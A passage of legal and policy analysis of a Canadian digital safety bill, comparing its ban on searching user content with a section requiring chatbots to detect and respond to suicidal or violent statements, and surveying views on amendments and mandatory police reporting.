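Under the one exception to Section 12, regulations may require technology that keeps child abuse material from being uploaded, which would allow compulsory hash-matching. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the regulator, Ofcom, a broader power to order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material that its users share, even in private messages. As passed, however, the Act was aimed at content that one user can send or show to another, rather than prompts that only a chatbot receives.

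For chatbots, section 51 of the Canadian bill is harder to reconcile with section 12. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. As with the American state laws, a chatbot can do this only if it can recognise such statements in any conversation.

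The government could reconcile the two sections by saying that a model which detects a threat while generating its answer is not "searching". It could also point out that section 12 concerns only "harmful content", a defined term that covers incitement to violence but not every confession of suicidal or violent thoughts. Both readings are plausible, and under either one the operator still examines everything its users write. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from the operator's duties, but not conversations with chatbots, so a large chatbot service must react when a user says he wants to shoot his classmates, even though the bill would not apply if he told a friend the same thing in a private message.

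Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that the bill and existing criminal law would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. British Columbia's attorney general disagrees and wants changes to the Criminal Code. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, by contrast, fears that platforms will suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The bill partly addresses this concern for social media operators, who need not take measures that limit expression unreasonably or disproportionately, but the equivalent section on chatbots contains no such limit.

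The most consequential amendment would make the guidelines on notifying the police binding. Section 51 would already oblige large chatbot services to detect violent intent in every conversation. If they also had to report what they detected, Canada would have something close to the full scanning law for threats of violence, even without an express duty to search. Considered alone, a duty to report what a company has found looks modest, and it is easy to defend after Tumbler Ridge.
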